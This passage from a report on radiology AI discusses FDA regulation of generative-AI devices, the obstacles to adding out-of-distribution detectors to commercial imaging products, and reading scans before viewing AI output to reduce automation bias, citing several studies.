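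The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), one idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This could include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. These methods could reveal that a model has become less accurate, but the clinicians' review would not protect a patient whose scan was not in the sample. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current requirements.

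### Why detectors are hard to add to commercial products

It is unclear whether any imaging product on the market includes an OOD detector. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices does not show which of them have one. Some products check image quality. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, gives a result only if the photographs are good enough. A check like this could still accept a sharp photograph of a condition the model was not trained on.

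Fang and colleagues write in their 2026 policy brief that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring. They attribute this partly to closed products. Most methods for estimating a model's reliability need its training data, its internal values or both, and vendors rarely share these. The Ensembled Monitoring Model needs neither, but it requires new labelled scans for each task.

A detector also has to fit into the clinician's work. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from radiology societies, warns that adding complex interfaces makes AI less useful and less acceptable to radiologists. A flag that arrives after the radiologist has finished the report would do little good. Many hospitals run AI from several vendors through another company's platform, and the Royal College advises them to establish which company is responsible for monitoring.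 Adding a detector from yet another company would make that harder to establish.

The detector might need monitoring too. In AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026), the regulatory consultant Hugh Harvey points out that AI used for quality assurance is itself high-risk under the AI Act. A scanner upgrade can also shift the scores of both the detector and the model it checks.

Liability could discourage vendors from offering out-of-distribution detection and hospitals from using it. The radiology societies note that when AI contributes to substandard care, the developer and the hospital may share responsibility with the clinician. A flag would create a record that the software had warned the clinician. This might help the vendor in a lawsuit but hurt a clinician who had overridden the flag, even if most flags were false alarms. If the detector had missed the error, a patient's lawyer might ask why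 the hospital relied on it. How courts would treat either case is uncertain.

Fang and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies that sell AI to hospitals to support monitoring. They also suggest that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in its accreditation of hospitals' AI programmes. They developed the Ensembled Monitoring Model, so they are not neutral about whether such systems are needed, but their proposal would address the lack of access, which hospitals cannot fix alone.

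### Reading the scan before seeing the AI output

Hospitals can try to reduce automation bias without an out-of-distribution detector by having clinicians interpret each scan before they see the AI's output. Radiologists call this using AI as a second reader. In concurrent reading, clinicians see the scan and the AI's output at the same time.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities on X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the method did not make them better at recognising its errors. They also found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an opinion first did not make them slower.

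Reading first also depends on clinicians doing it properly. Alberdi and colleagues told participants to look at each mammogram before the prompts, but this did not prevent omission errors. Clinicians who know they can easily see the AI's answer may only glance at the scan. Software could require them to record an opinion before it shows the output, as in the veterinary experiment, but a careless opinion would also meet that requirement.

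Another reason to keep clinicians reading independently is that a hospital can lose its AI tool. A London hospital lost its chest X-ray triage tool in 2025 because the funding ran out, and some trainees found they could no longer report confidently without it, according to the radiologist Susan Shelmerdine's account in AuntMinnieEurope. This is one hospital's experience, and nobody has shown that reading first would have prevented the problem.

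How much time radiologists would lose by reading each scan without AI first depends on how AI saves time. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, AI shortened the average reading by 43 seconds. With a first reading done without AI, the radiologists would probably have lost that saving and needed more time to compare their findings with the AI's. The saving in the MASAI screening trial would be easier to keep, because much of it came from using one radiologist instead of two for mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk.

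If physicians drew every contour before seeing the model's version, the model would save them little work. They could instead look through the scan and note anything unusual, such as fluid or an unclear tumour edge, before displaying the model's contour. This would take less time, but no experiment has tested whether it helps.

A hospital could also require clinicians to read a random sample of scans, such as one in 20, before seeing the AI's answer. This would protect few patients directly, but auditors could use these readings to measure how often the AI disagrees with unaided clinicians, and how often clinicians change a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.
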